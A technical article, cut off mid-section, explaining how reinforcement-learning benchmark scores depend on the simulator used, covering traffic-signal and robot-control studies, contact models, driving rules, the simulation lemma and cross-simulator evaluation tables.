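# Why reinforcement-learning benchmark results depend on the simulator, and how to test whether a comparison is fair

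## What a benchmark score in reinforcement learning is made of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that grades the result, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Researchers have used it to play Go, steer robots, time traffic lights and cool data centres. Trial and error on real machinery is slow and sometimes dangerous, so most research takes place in simulators, and researchers compare methods by their scores on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks. A method's score can change a good deal when the simulator changes, even if the method stays the same. To judge whether such a change matters, one first has to know what goes into the score.

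### The loop and its vocabulary

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the learner receives an observation $o_t$ (say, the number of cars waiting in each lane) and chooses an action $a_t$ (which direction gets green). The simulated world then moves on, and the learner receives a reward $r_{t+1}$ and a new observation. An episode is one pass through this loop from a starting situation to an end, which comes when a robot falls over, a task succeeds or the clock runs out. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

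$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze with a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a learner that exits in 15 to 17 steps has a return of about 0.85, and one that wanders for 200 steps gets about 0.13. Published scores often leave the discount out. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that on the Atari video games, most algorithms learn to maximise the discounted return while papers report the plain sum, so the reported number differs from the one the algorithm optimised.

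A policy is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that chooses an action from what it observes. An algorithm is the learning procedure that produces a policy, and running it again produces a different policy. Hyper-parameters are the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the size of each learning update. Patterson and colleagues compare a trained learner to a laboratory rat, an algorithm with all its hyper-parameters fixed to a subspecies, and an algorithm with its settings still open to a species. Just as rats of one subspecies differ by birth and upbringing, learners from one algorithm differ because their networks start from random weights and because each learner generates its own training data by acting. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Thirty learners from a single algorithm varied widely in the maze, so a claim about an algorithm needs many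 training runs. A claim about one finished policy can be tested without retraining if there are enough test episodes.

### Simulator, environment, benchmark

Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues complain in *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning* that people use the word "simulator" for three different layers of software. "MuJoCo", for instance, is the name of a physics engine, but people also use it loosely for a set of walking-robot tasks that run on that engine. The simulator is the program that computes how the simulated world moves from one time step to the next. The environment is the simulator plus the code that defines observations, actions, rewards and the end of an episode. A scenario is the fixed input of a test, such as a road network with its traffic, and a benchmark is a collection of environments and scenarios with a rule for scoring.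 In reinforcement-learning theory, an environment is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. The simulator supplies the transition function, and the code around it supplies nearly everything else.

Traffic-signal control is one of two fields with good published numbers on what happens when the simulator changes. The learner sets the lights at one or more intersections, and the usual score is the average time a vehicle takes to cross the network. According to *VissimRL* (2026), SUMO came from the German Aerospace Center in 2002 and is among the most widely used traffic simulators in academia. CityFlow followed in 2019, and its developers built it for speed and for reinforcement learning. Both simulate every vehicle individually but use somewhat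 different driving rules. *LibSignal* (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2022) lists 21 learning methods with their original simulators, 11 from SUMO and 10 from CityFlow, so comparing published travel times often means comparing simulators as much as methods. Studies usually add controllers that do not learn, such as fixed timing or MaxPressure, which gives green to the direction with the largest difference between the queues before and after the intersection.

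The other field is robot control, where many benchmarks use the physics engines MuJoCo and PhysX. LIBERO and RoboCasa run on MuJoCo, while RoboTwin and ManiSkill run on PhysX. A script checks each episode for success, and the score is the share of episodes that pass. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a RoboTwin episode in which a policy puts a can into a basket and lets go. PhysX then wrongly computes that the can overlaps the basket wall and removes the overlap within one physics step of 4 milliseconds, which makes the can fly out at 22 metres per second. The benchmark records this as a failure of the policy. A contact artifact is motion like this, which an engine produces at a contact and which neither the robot nor gravity explains.

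### The ingredients

Two lines summarise how a score comes about. Training turns an algorithm $A$ into a policy $\pi$, and testing turns the policy into a number:

$$\pi = A(h, b, s;\ M, C, X) \qquad\qquad \text{score} = m(\pi;\ M', C', X', s')$$

The letters stand for hyper-parameters $h$, training budget $b$, seed $s$, simulator $M$, task code $C$, scenario $X$ and metric $m$. The primes mark test conditions, which may differ from training conditions. A fair comparison has to address each of these, and the order in which it does so matters.

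| Ingredient | Traffic signals | Robots | Step that deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | road network, arriving vehicles | objects, starting positions | match the task |
| Task code | when a car counts as queuing | when a can counts as in the basket | match the task |
| Simulator | SUMO or CityFlow | MuJoCo or PhysX | calibrate one against the other |
| Metric | average travel time | success rate | choose the metric |
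| Hyper-parameters | learning rate | learning rate | tune |
| Training budget | number of simulated hours | number of steps or GPU hours | set along with tuning |
| Seed | starting weights, exploration | starting weights, exploration | repeat runs and analyse |

If two environments define a queuing car differently, a researcher who calibrates before noticing this will adjust the driving parameters until the two queue lengths agree, which hides the mistake. Tuning before choosing the metric causes a similar problem, because it selects settings that are best for a different metric. The remaining steps, after the runs, are to search the failures for those the simulator caused and to compare the results with the real system where one exists.

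Any ingredient in the table can change the result of a comparison on its own. In task code, one example is how a benchmark handles Atari games that give the player several lives. Castro shows that ending the episode at the loss of one life has a large effect on the reported performance of DQN, a standard algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action. Two popular software libraries do this by default and two do not. Robot benchmarks have a similar problem with their success checks. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) cites a manual audit of LIBERO, RoboTwin and other suites that found 22 bugs and four design limitations. Scenarios matter as much as task code. In *LightSim*, Su and Deng (2026) ran five non-learning controllers on the street networks of six cities inside one simulator. The average rank correlation between cities was 0.12 (1 means the same order, -1 the reverse),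 so the ranking in one city barely predicts the ranking in another.

The choice of metric can hide a difference between methods. On a four-by-four grid in CityFlow, Mei and colleagues found that all six learned methods let 1,473 vehicles through, although average travel time ranged from 134 to 228 seconds. Tuning hyper-parameters can reverse a ranking. Castro recalls that SimPLe's inventors reported that it beat the older Rainbow algorithm on a short Atari benchmark, but Rainbow came out well ahead after a later team tuned it properly. The effect of seeds can depend on the simulator. When Su and Deng trained A2C with five seeds, two runs collapsed in their own simulator, LightSim, while all five converged in SUMO.

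### Moving a policy and retraining an algorithm

"We compared the method in both simulators" can describe two different experiments. A researcher may run one finished policy, unchanged, in a simulator where it never trained. Or the researcher may train the same algorithm from scratch in each simulator and compare the two resulting policies.

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) trained two controllers on each of ten road networks in CityFlow and, after calibration, ran the same policies in SUMO. Travel time rose in all twenty cases, by 0.3 to 19 seconds. This residual, the difference that remains after calibration, was 4 seconds on a network where trips take about 355 seconds, and 13 seconds on a Cologne intersection where they take 42. These figures probably understate the gap a little, because the team selected the saved policies partly for how closely their results matched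 in the two simulators. They also don't show whether travel is slower in SUMO under any controller or whether these policies had adapted to CityFlow. A reference controller, which does not learn and runs unchanged in every simulator for comparison, can help distinguish these explanations.

Mei and colleagues trained a policy-gradient algorithm called MAPG separately in two simulators, CityFlow and SUMO. On a single Cologne intersection, it reached 47 seconds in CityFlow, the best result of all the methods there, and 1,106 seconds in SUMO, the second worst. MAPG learns slowly, and training stopped after 200 iterations in both simulators, so it more likely had not yet learned the task in SUMO. Nobody ran the CityFlow policy in SUMO, so the table doesn't show whether the same policy would score worse there.

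A cross-evaluation table, with the training simulator in rows and the test simulator in columns, holds both experiments. Write $J(A \to B)$ for the score of a policy trained in simulator $A$ and tested in $B$. Then

$$J(B \to B) - J(A \to A) = \big[J(B \to B) - J(A \to B)\big] + \big[J(A \to B) - J(A \to A)\big]$$

The left side is the gap measured by retraining. The last bracket is the change measured by moving a policy to another simulator, and the bracket before it is the advantage of having trained in the test simulator. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the numbers for a humanoid robot that imitates a shuttle run. A policy trained in an engine called MotrixSim succeeded in 100 of 100 episodes there and in 92 of 100 in a version of MuJoCo. A policy trained in that version of MuJoCo succeeded in 97 of 100 there. Retraining therefore shows a gap of only 3 points, because training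 in the test simulator recovers 5 of the 8 points lost in the move. These sizes are rough, since they come from one policy per engine and 100 episodes per result.

Jia and colleagues also warn against comparing returns across training runs. Their walking task uses different reward terms in the two engines, so returns of 408 and 354 for the two native policies do not show which one walks better. Moving either policy to the other engine changed its return by less than 1 per cent. This comparison is meaningful because they kept each policy's own reward weights throughout.

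Some experiments fall between the two. Su and Deng trained a DQN policy in LightSim, recorded the timing it settled on (about 20 seconds of green one way and 17.5 the other) and replayed that timing in SUMO. Average delay there was 27.5 seconds, compared with 136 seconds under an even 30-second split. This tested only the fixed timing, because the policy itself, which would react to the traffic it observes, never ran in SUMO.

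### Scores, rankings and predictions

A comparison can support a claim about an absolute score ("this controller gives a travel time of 50 seconds"), about a ranking ("this controller beats that one"), or about the real system.

A claim about an absolute score holds beyond one simulator only if other simulators give about the same number on a metric that could have differed. Su and Deng found that SUMO and LightSim gave almost identical throughput at a single intersection, about 3,540 vehicles an hour for practically every controller. Demand there was below capacity, so nearly every vehicle that entered also left, whatever the lights did. But average delay under fixed timing was 0.7 seconds in LightSim and 8.1 seconds in SUMO.

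Such shifts do not affect rankings, which explains why careful authors claim only rankings. Mei and colleagues state that they do not claim identical performance across simulators and that they emphasise relative performance. A ranking needs several methods and enough runs to distinguish those with adjacent ranks. On a four-by-four grid, Su and Deng found that the algorithm PPO ranked above DQN in LightSim but below it in SUMO. The rank correlation is -1, but with two algorithms it could only have been 1 or -1. The observations, rewards and actions also differed between the two environments, so the reversal is not evidence against either simulator.

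Claims about a real system need runs on that system, and these can show that a simulator ranks policies correctly but gets their scores wrong. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, built a simulated copy of a low-cost robot arm and ran five policies, with identical weights, in simulation and on the physical arm. Simulation overstated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but ranked all five in the same order as the real arm. Five policies can be ordered in 120 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck. That validates the simulation only for that setup. Hickok cites a study with 1,115 real trials in which SIMPLER, an earlier simulated test suite that had ranked real policies well, agreed only weakly with the robot's results. Simulation can also understate success. In *SimFoundry* (2026), three policies stacked dishes with success rates of 100, 100 and 40 per cent in reality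 and 34, 64 and 0 per cent in simulation. Most of the policies scored poorly in a rival simulator, PolaRiS.

### Solving a simulator or using it as a stand-in

Whether a comparison is fair also depends on why the researcher is using a simulator. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy*, distinguish two purposes. An engineer who wants the best controller for a simulated wastewater plant or the strongest possible Go program is solving a simulator. A researcher who wants to know which algorithm would learn well while running a real plant is using the simulator as a proxy for deployment.

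The difference matters because actions in a simulator have no real consequences. A program can run a thousand copies of it side by side, reset it to any state, or try several actions from one state and keep the best. Anyone whose aim is to solve the simulator should exploit all of this. In deployment there is only one plant, and mistakes cannot be undone. PQN, a recent algorithm, learns from up to 1,024 copies at once. Comparing it with an algorithm that learns from a single stream of experience is fair if the aim is a good final policy and the comparison counts the total computation. If the aim is to predict learning in a real plant, the comparison gives PQN an advantage it would not have there. Vandergrift and colleagues show that PQN learns much more slowly with a single copy of a small arcade game. Hyper-parameter searches raise the same problem, since each discarded trial would have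 been a real and possibly costly failure in the plant. The metric also depends on the aim. It is the return of the best policy found when solving a simulator, and the return collected during learning when predicting deployment.

One objection is that the purpose of a benchmark experiment is always clear from context. One reply cites Dreamer, an algorithm that reached leading results in the game Minecraft. Dreamer learns its own model of the game to plan with, which would be pointless for someone who only wanted to solve Minecraft and could plan with the game itself. Yet it trains on 64 copies of the game, which no deployed system could do.

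They set aside a third use, sim-to-real, in which a policy is trained in a simulator and then used in the real world. Much of the traffic and robot research is of this kind. Running parallel copies of the simulator is legitimate during such training, and the right experiment is to move the finished policy to a new environment. For the proxy use, which studies the algorithm, the right experiment is to retrain the algorithm in each simulator under the limits that deployment would impose.

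## How a simulator's internal rules change the score of an unchanged policy

When a researcher moves a finished policy from PhysX to MuJoCo, or from CityFlow to SUMO, the policy's weights stay the same but the transition function changes. The simulator's developers made dozens of small decisions in writing that function, and many of them are now default settings that users seldom look at.

### One step of a physics engine

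A physics engine advances time in short steps. In each step, it finds the bodies that touch, computes the forces that keep them from passing through each other, and updates every velocity and position. The length of a step, called the time step, is 4 milliseconds in RoboTwin and 2 in LIBERO and RoboCasa. The policy acts far less often, so one action usually spans many physics steps.

A long time step can make simulated contact inaccurate. With a 4 ms step, a fingertip moving at half a metre per second can sink 2 mm into an object before the engine responds. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) describes a test in which MuJoCo's developers closed a simulated hand around a capsule and found the largest time step at which the hand still held it in each of four engines. These limits differed by a factor of 500, from milliseconds down to tens of microseconds, and MuJoCo tolerated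 the longest steps. The developers had an interest in that result, used only simple shapes, and left open whether tuning would have helped the engines written for games. Still, the test shows that a grasp can fail because of the time step alone.

The integrator is the formula that turns forces into new velocities and positions. An object released from rest falls 49 mm in a tenth of a second. A simulator that updates its position every 4 ms, using the speed at the end of each step, puts it 2 mm lower.

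Contact forces depend on one another, so the force under the bottom box in a stack depends on every force above it. Most engines therefore approximate the forces in repeated passes, called solver iterations, and stop after a set number. The remaining error is largest when a heavy body presses on a light one. Abuelsamen cites a comparison in which a widely used family of solvers failed to converge on stacked cubes whose masses ranged from a gram to a tonne. In the same comparison, a four-legged robot walking on flat ground moved at almost the same speed under every contact model. Walking involves a few contacts with something much heavier than the robot, while a hand holding a light object has many contacts at once, all close to slipping. Changing the engine should therefore lower the scores of grasping policies more than those of walking policies.

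In most engines, friction follows Coulomb's law, which limits the sideways force at a contact to the normal force times a coefficient. The permitted forces form a cone. Abuelsamen writes that PhysX, Bullet and ODE replace the cone with a pyramid, whose flat sides make the computation easier. A four-sided pyramid that limits the two sideways directions separately allows up to 1.41 times as much friction along the diagonal as along either direction alone, so whether an object slips can depend on the direction of the push.

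Two settings that get less attention are joint armature and number precision. Armature is extra inertia at each joint. An electric motor's rotor spins many times for each turn of the joint and resists changes of speed, so a realistic model adds the rotor's inertia times the square of the gear ratio. If a model leaves armature at zero, the same torque accelerates the joint faster. PhysX computes with about seven significant digits and MuJoCo, by default, with about sixteen. The rounding is tiny, but programmers choose thresholds to suit it. The PhysX version in RoboTwin treats a triangle as having no area when the square of twice its area, with lengths in metres, is below $2^{-23}$, the rounding unit of seven-digit arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues found that small pieces of a thin basket wall fall below that limit.

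### Hard contact and soft contact

MuJoCo and PhysX differ most in what they do once two bodies overlap. PhysX has hard contact: it pushes the bodies apart within a single step, at any speed up to a configurable maximum. MuJoCo has soft contact, which behaves like a stiff, damped spring and removes the overlap over several steps. Its default time constant is 20 ms. For an overlap of 20 mm and a step of 4 ms, the average separation speeds are

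$$\frac{20\ \text{mm}}{4\ \text{ms}} = 5\ \text{m/s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{20\ \text{mm}}{20\ \text{ms}} = 1\ \text{m/s}.$$

The higher speed is enough to throw a can out of a basket. Zhou and colleagues measured the actual speeds by placing RoboTwin's 10-gram can at 300 positions inside its basket, with no robot present, and running each engine. They counted a can as thrown if it left at 1 m/s or more and travelled at least 4 cm.

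| Engine and setting | Exit speed (m/s) | Time to remove the overlap (ms) | Cans thrown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 8.77 | 2.6 | 91 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 16.78 | 1.4 | 90 |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 1.36 | 16.5 | 65 |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0.14 | 169 | 0 |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 0.56 | 38.6 | 5 |
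| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 1.99 | 10.6 | 42 |

The simple division gives only the right order of magnitude. In MuJoCo, the can left at about half the predicted speed, because the spring weakens as the overlap shrinks and takes longer than 20 ms to remove it. In PhysX, the can left faster than predicted, and raising the position iterations from 10 to 32 and the velocity iterations from 1 to 8 nearly doubled its speed. Users normally raise these numbers to make a simulation more accurate, but here the extra iterations probably enforced a separation that was wrong to begin with, since the can and the wall were not really overlapping.

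The table also shows that much of the contrast depends on settings. A low cap makes PhysX gentler than MuJoCo, and a short time constant makes MuJoCo throw 42 per cent of the cans. A paper that compares PhysX with MuJoCo is therefore partly comparing their default settings.

MuJoCo's soft contact lets an object at rest sink slightly into whatever supports it, by an amount that depends on the chosen stiffness. Friction is soft too, so a foot that should stand still can creep across the floor, and an object can slowly slide out of a grip. A policy trained with hard contact never had to correct for these effects.

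### The driving rules of SUMO and CityFlow

Traffic simulators have no contact forces, but they also have a time step, usually one second, and a formula for updating positions. Both SUMO and CityFlow start from a car-following model that Stefan Krauß published in 1998, in which each driver goes as fast as possible while still being able to stop if the car in front brakes hard. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *CityFlow*, give their version as the lowest of five limits: the car's acceleration, the speed limit, a minimum headway, the rules of the intersection, and a collision-free speed $s$ that solves

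$$\frac{v_F + s}{2}\,\Delta + \frac{s^2}{2d_F} = \text{gap} + \frac{v_L^2}{2d_L}.$$

Here $v_F$ and $v_L$ are the current speeds of the following and leading cars, $d_F$ and $d_L$ are their maximum braking rates, and $\Delta$ is the time step. The left side is the distance the follower covers in this step plus the distance it then needs to stop. The right side is the gap plus the leader's stopping distance. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 20 m behind a stationary car, with braking of 4.5 m/s², is allowed to drive at 9.6 m/s for the next second.

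The term $(v_F+s)/2$ means that CityFlow moves a car at the average of its old and new speeds, which is called a ballistic update. SUMO's default, an Euler update, moves it at the new speed for the whole step. If a car pulls away from a light at 2 m/s² for five one-second steps, it reaches 10 m/s in either simulator but travels 30 m under SUMO's formula and 25 m under CityFlow's. The 5 m difference is a full car length for every car that starts from rest. Zhang and colleagues chose the ballistic update because it is more realistic when steps are as long as a second.

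Lane changing also differs. A CityFlow car changes lane when the next lane has more free space or when its route requires it. In SUMO's default model, drivers also make room for others and return to the right-hand lane. SUMO has four other features that are not among the rules Zhang and colleagues describe.

| Feature | In SUMO | Likely effect on a signal policy from CityFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Random braking | on by default; each driver loses up to half of one step's acceleration at random | fewer cars clear the light during each green |
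| Pedestrians and their signals | optional | turning cars wait for people to cross |
| Rerouting | optional; drivers change route to avoid congestion | a jam draws less new traffic |
| Teleporting | on by default; SUMO lifts out a car that has been stuck for 300 seconds and puts it back further along its route | a gridlock that would last in CityFlow dissolves |

Random braking in SUMO reduces a driver's standard acceleration of 2.6 m/s² by a quarter on average, so cars pull away at about 2 m/s². If a policy learned in CityFlow how many cars can get through a ten-second green light, fewer would get through in SUMO. Teleporting can have the opposite effect, improving a bad policy's score by moving stuck cars out of a jam the policy caused.

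Zhang and colleagues compared average trip times in CityFlow and SUMO at five traffic volumes, from 100 to 500 vehicles an hour. The differences ranged from 0.04 to 1.06 per cent, which they considered reasonable. But trips took 41 to 46 seconds at every volume, so there was hardly any queueing, and the rules above matter only when cars get in each other's way. The difference also grew with traffic. CityFlow's trips were 0.03 seconds longer than SUMO's at the lowest volume and 0.48 seconds shorter at the highest. On larger networks, as the previous section described, Al Rafi and colleagues found gaps of up to 19 seconds even after calibration.

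### Why small differences grow

Small differences between simulators, such as half a second in one trip or 2 mm in one fall, can add up when they recur at every step. The simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002, gives a limit on how much they can change a policy's score.

Take two simulators with the same states, actions and rewards, and transition functions $P$ and $\hat P$. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose that this distance between $P$ and $\hat P$ never exceeds $e$, and that every reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Let $V(s)$ and $\hat V(s)$ be the expected discounted returns of one fixed policy, starting from state $s$, in the two simulators. Then

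$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \;\le\; \frac{e\,\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof needs only a few lines, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) follows the same route. The return from a state is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected return from the next state $s'$. The immediate rewards are equal and cancel, which leaves

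$$V(s)-\hat V(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s')]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big].$$

The first bracket averages $V$ over two slightly different distributions. Since $V$ lies between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the two averages differ by at most $e\,R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The last term is at most $\gamma D$, where $D$ is the largest gap between $V$ and $\hat V$ at any state. So $D \le \gamma e R_{\max}/(1-\gamma) + \gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives the lemma.

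With $\gamma = 0.99$, $e = 0.001$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the bound is $0.001 \times 0.99 / 0.01^2 = 9.9$. A difference of one part in a thousand per step can thus move the score by almost a tenth of the highest possible return, which is 100. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ stands for the roughly 100 steps on which the simulators can differ, and the other for the return that remains to be earned at each of them. Errors in the reward matter much less because they accumulate without the second factor. A reward that is off by 0.001 at every step shifts the return by at most 0.1.

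Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the classic formula is too pessimistic. It counts a fresh chance of divergence at every step, even for runs that have already diverged. Their exact worst case, for equal rewards and $R_{\max}=1$, is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)},$$

which gives 9.0 in place of 9.9. (Their paper measures the error as the sum of absolute differences, which is twice $e$.) At $e = 0.01$ the classic formula gives 99, which is nearly the whole scale, and the exact one gives about 50. They also constructed a pair of simulators that reaches the limit. In robot terms, the robot stands safely for ever in one simulator. In the other it has a 0.001 chance of falling at each step, and after a fall it collects nothing.

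Switching between real simulators usually changes a policy's score by less than the worst case, partly because a policy visits only some states. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces the worst-case error with the average error over the states the policy visits, but adds a factor of two. For example, if two traffic simulators differ only in how they model gridlock, a controller that never lets a road fill up will score the same in both, while one that causes gridlock will not. The effect of changing the simulator therefore depends on the policy as well as on the simulators.

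The lemma also fits physics engines badly. MuJoCo and PhysX are essentially deterministic, so if their predicted positions for a can differ by a micrometre, the total variation distance between their predictions is 1, and the bound allows any score. In such engines, the effect of a small difference depends on whether the motion amplifies it. If a one-metre pole with a weight at the top is balanced on its end and nothing steadies it, a displacement of 1 mm grows to about 26 cm within two seconds. A policy that observes the pole and corrects it keeps the difference small. The same gap between engines can therefore make a recorded sequence of actions fail but barely affect a policy that responds to what it observes.

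The lemma also doesn't settle whether a ranking changes. If two policies' scores can each move by 9.9 points, and they move in opposite directions, the gap between them can change by 19.8. A 25-point lead in one simulator is therefore sure to hold in the other, but a 5-point lead may not. Many simulator changes move every policy's score in the same direction. For example, slower starts from a red light add delay under any signal controller. Whether the ranking changes depends on the interaction, which is the amount by which the gap between two methods changes when the simulator changes. The lemma only limits how large the interaction can be, and even that limit is usually unknown because nobody can measure $e$ over every state of a real simulator. Lobel and Parr derive a related limit for training, showing that a policy that is optimal in one simulator falls short of the best policy for the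 other by at most twice the lemma's bound on a single policy's change in score.

### What happened when researchers moved policies

An early large test came from Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* They took five standard control tasks for which versions on different engines already existed, and seven learning algorithms. For each combination of task, version and algorithm they trained 100 policies from 100 seeds, and they ran every policy for 100 episodes in every version of its task. The simplest task was cart-pole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright and the highest score is 200. The algorithm PPO produced this cross-evaluation table, in which each entry is an average over the 100 policies:

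| Trained in | Tested in Bullet | Tested in Gym | Tested in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 194.8 | 25.5 | 13.3 |
| Gym | 18.1 | 193.2 | 75.6 |
| ODE | 22.5 | 118.0 | 195.0 |

Each group of policies nearly solved the task only in the simulator where it had trained. Scores in that simulator did not show which individual policies would transfer well. The ODE policies' scores had a standard deviation of 9.5 in ODE and 66 in Gym, where most reached 200 and the others did much worse. A study that moved a single policy from ODE to Gym could have reported success or failure depending on the policy's seed.

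The table doesn't isolate the effect of the physics engine, because the versions of each task differ in other ways too. Gym's cart-pole uses a few hand-written equations of motion instead of a physics engine. In Ant, a walking task, most of the variables that the Bullet version reports are placeholders. On the pendulum task, policies that the algorithm DDPG trained in MuJoCo scored 17 out of 200 there and 105 in Bullet, most likely because Bullet's version is easier. That weakens the paper's conclusion that MuJoCo is the best engine to train in, because policies trained on a harder version would cope with an easier one regardless of the engines. The study is good evidence that scores don't carry over between task versions, but it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from physics.

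More recent robot studies keep more of the task fixed. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a four-legged robot with an arm on its back, using Isaac Gym, which runs on PhysX. They then ran the same policy and control software in MuJoCo. In both simulators, the robot followed a 23-second series of commands to walk and turn, with the arm held low, in the middle and high. Almost all of the policy's average errors in following the commands were as low or lower in MuJoCo, where it had never trained. With the arm low, its error in turning speed was 0.231 radians per second in Isaac Gym and 0.123 in MuJoCo.

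Isaac Gym's rigid contacts made the robot oscillate when the arm was low. In MuJoCo it moved smoothly, but its feet slid even when it stood still. Liu and colleagues then raised a MuJoCo setting from 1 to 100 to make friction stiffer relative to the normal force. The sliding almost stopped, and the errors while standing fell to zero. They warn that this improvement comes from unrealistically strong grip and is not evidence of a good policy.

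Their averages also show that the effect of arm position depends on the simulator, although they conclude that the low position is the hardest in every one. In Isaac Gym, the turning error is twice as large in the low position as in the other two. In MuJoCo with default friction, the turning errors for the three positions are within 0.005 of each other, and the low position has the smallest error on forward speed. On the real robot, the low position made walking slower and less fluid, but the persistent oscillation did not appear. All these results come from one policy, and differences of a few thousandths probably mean nothing.

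One default setting can affect a policy's score more than the contact model does. In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-legged robot to stand and move on its hind legs in Isaac Gym, which sets each joint's rotor inertia to zero by default. They report that the policy fails in MuJoCo with zero rotor inertia, but give no failure rate or explanation. One plausible cause is that, in MuJoCo's solver, joints with so little inertia respond too violently to the robot's stiff motor control. No run failed when the inertia in the MuJoCo test was 0.005 kg m².

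Even then, the results depended on the metric. Across six test conditions, the squared error in turning speed was 1.8 to 3.2 times as large in MuJoCo as in Isaac Gym. At a friction coefficient of 1.0, for example, it was 0.50 in MuJoCo and 0.17 in Isaac Gym. The squared error in linear speed was smaller in MuJoCo in all six conditions. Two rows of the results table describe identical settings but list turning errors in Isaac Gym of 0.17 and 0.23, which gives an unintended measure of noise. The difference between the engines in turning error is well beyond that noise, but the difference in linear-speed error in any single condition is not.

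Jia and colleagues found that changing the simulator usually left a policy's success rate unchanged. In the experiment that included the previous section's shuttle run, they moved policies in both directions between MotrixSim and their version of MuJoCo, on four tasks with a humanoid robot. In six of the eight moves, the policy succeeded in 100 of 100 episodes before and after. The success rate fell only for the two shuttle-run policies. Movement sometimes became less accurate even when the success rate did not change. For a dance, the average error in joint position stayed at about 2 cm, but for a flip off a wall it rose from about 4.4 cm to about 6 cm, an increase of a third in one direction and 44 per cent in the other.

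Three factors may explain why these policies transferred so much better than the cart-pole policies of 2020. Jia and colleagues wrote each task once and ran it on both engines, which removes differences in task code. Many of their tasks also vary friction, mass or pushes during training, so the policies had already trained under a range of physical conditions. And the robot mostly touches the floor with its feet, the kind of contact for which engines' results differ least. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also involves neither PhysX nor a robot hand, so it provides little evidence that a grasping policy would transfer from RoboTwin to MuJoCo.

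### Why the name of the framework is no longer enough

Until recently, readers could roughly tell which physics a paper used from the name of its robot simulator. Isaac Gym, for example, used PhysX with hard contact. Its successor, Isaac Lab, can run PhysX 5, but Abuelsamen points out that it also offers a second backend, in which the Newton engine runs MuJoCo's soft contacts on a graphics processor. Two papers that both name Isaac Lab can therefore use different contact models, which was the difference between a thrown can and a resting one.

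The name Newton covers several solvers. One wraps the GPU version of MuJoCo, another is a contact solver called Kamino, and two more correct positions directly. Older simulator names have also become ambiguous. MuJoCo offers several solvers, and its GPU version lacks both one of these solvers and the extra pass that suppresses slow sliding. PhysX 4 and PhysX 5 handle collisions differently for hollow or concave objects.

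In *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization*, Qiu, Harrison and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that picks up mugs by the handle. It succeeded in 93 to 94 per cent of attempts in PhysX, where it had trained, and in 85 to 90 per cent in Newton, where the extra failures were mostly grips that missed the handle. The drop of about six points may not be due to the engine alone, because the Newton test also used simplified collision shapes for the fingers and the handle, a scripted lift once both fingers touched the mug, and disturbances to the robot's starting height. The description of the test doesn't name the solver used within Newton, so a reader cannot tell whether the policy met soft contact or something else.

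A simulator's version and settings can change the score of an unchanged policy, so a reader needs to know them to reproduce a result. For a robot task, they are the engine's version, the physics time step, the contact solver, the number of solver iterations, the friction settings and the joint inertia. The Isaac Lab paper doesn't give the time step or the number of solver iterations for any task. For SUMO, the reader needs the version, the step length, the position update method, the amount of random braking and the waiting time before teleporting.

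## Giving both simulators the same task, scenarios and data

Two research groups can run the same version of the same engine with the same settings and still test their algorithms on different tasks. Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, two popular collections of test tasks, each include a one-legged robot called Hopper that has to hop forward, and both versions run on MuJoCo. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, trained the same algorithms on each, with 30 seeds. In Gym, the algorithm SAC solved the task, and MBPO and ALM, which also learn a model of how the robot moves, did as well or better. In the DeepMind version, MBPO and ALM collected no reward. SAC learned a little but scored far below the roughly 500 points, out of a possible 1,000, that the best recent algorithms reach.

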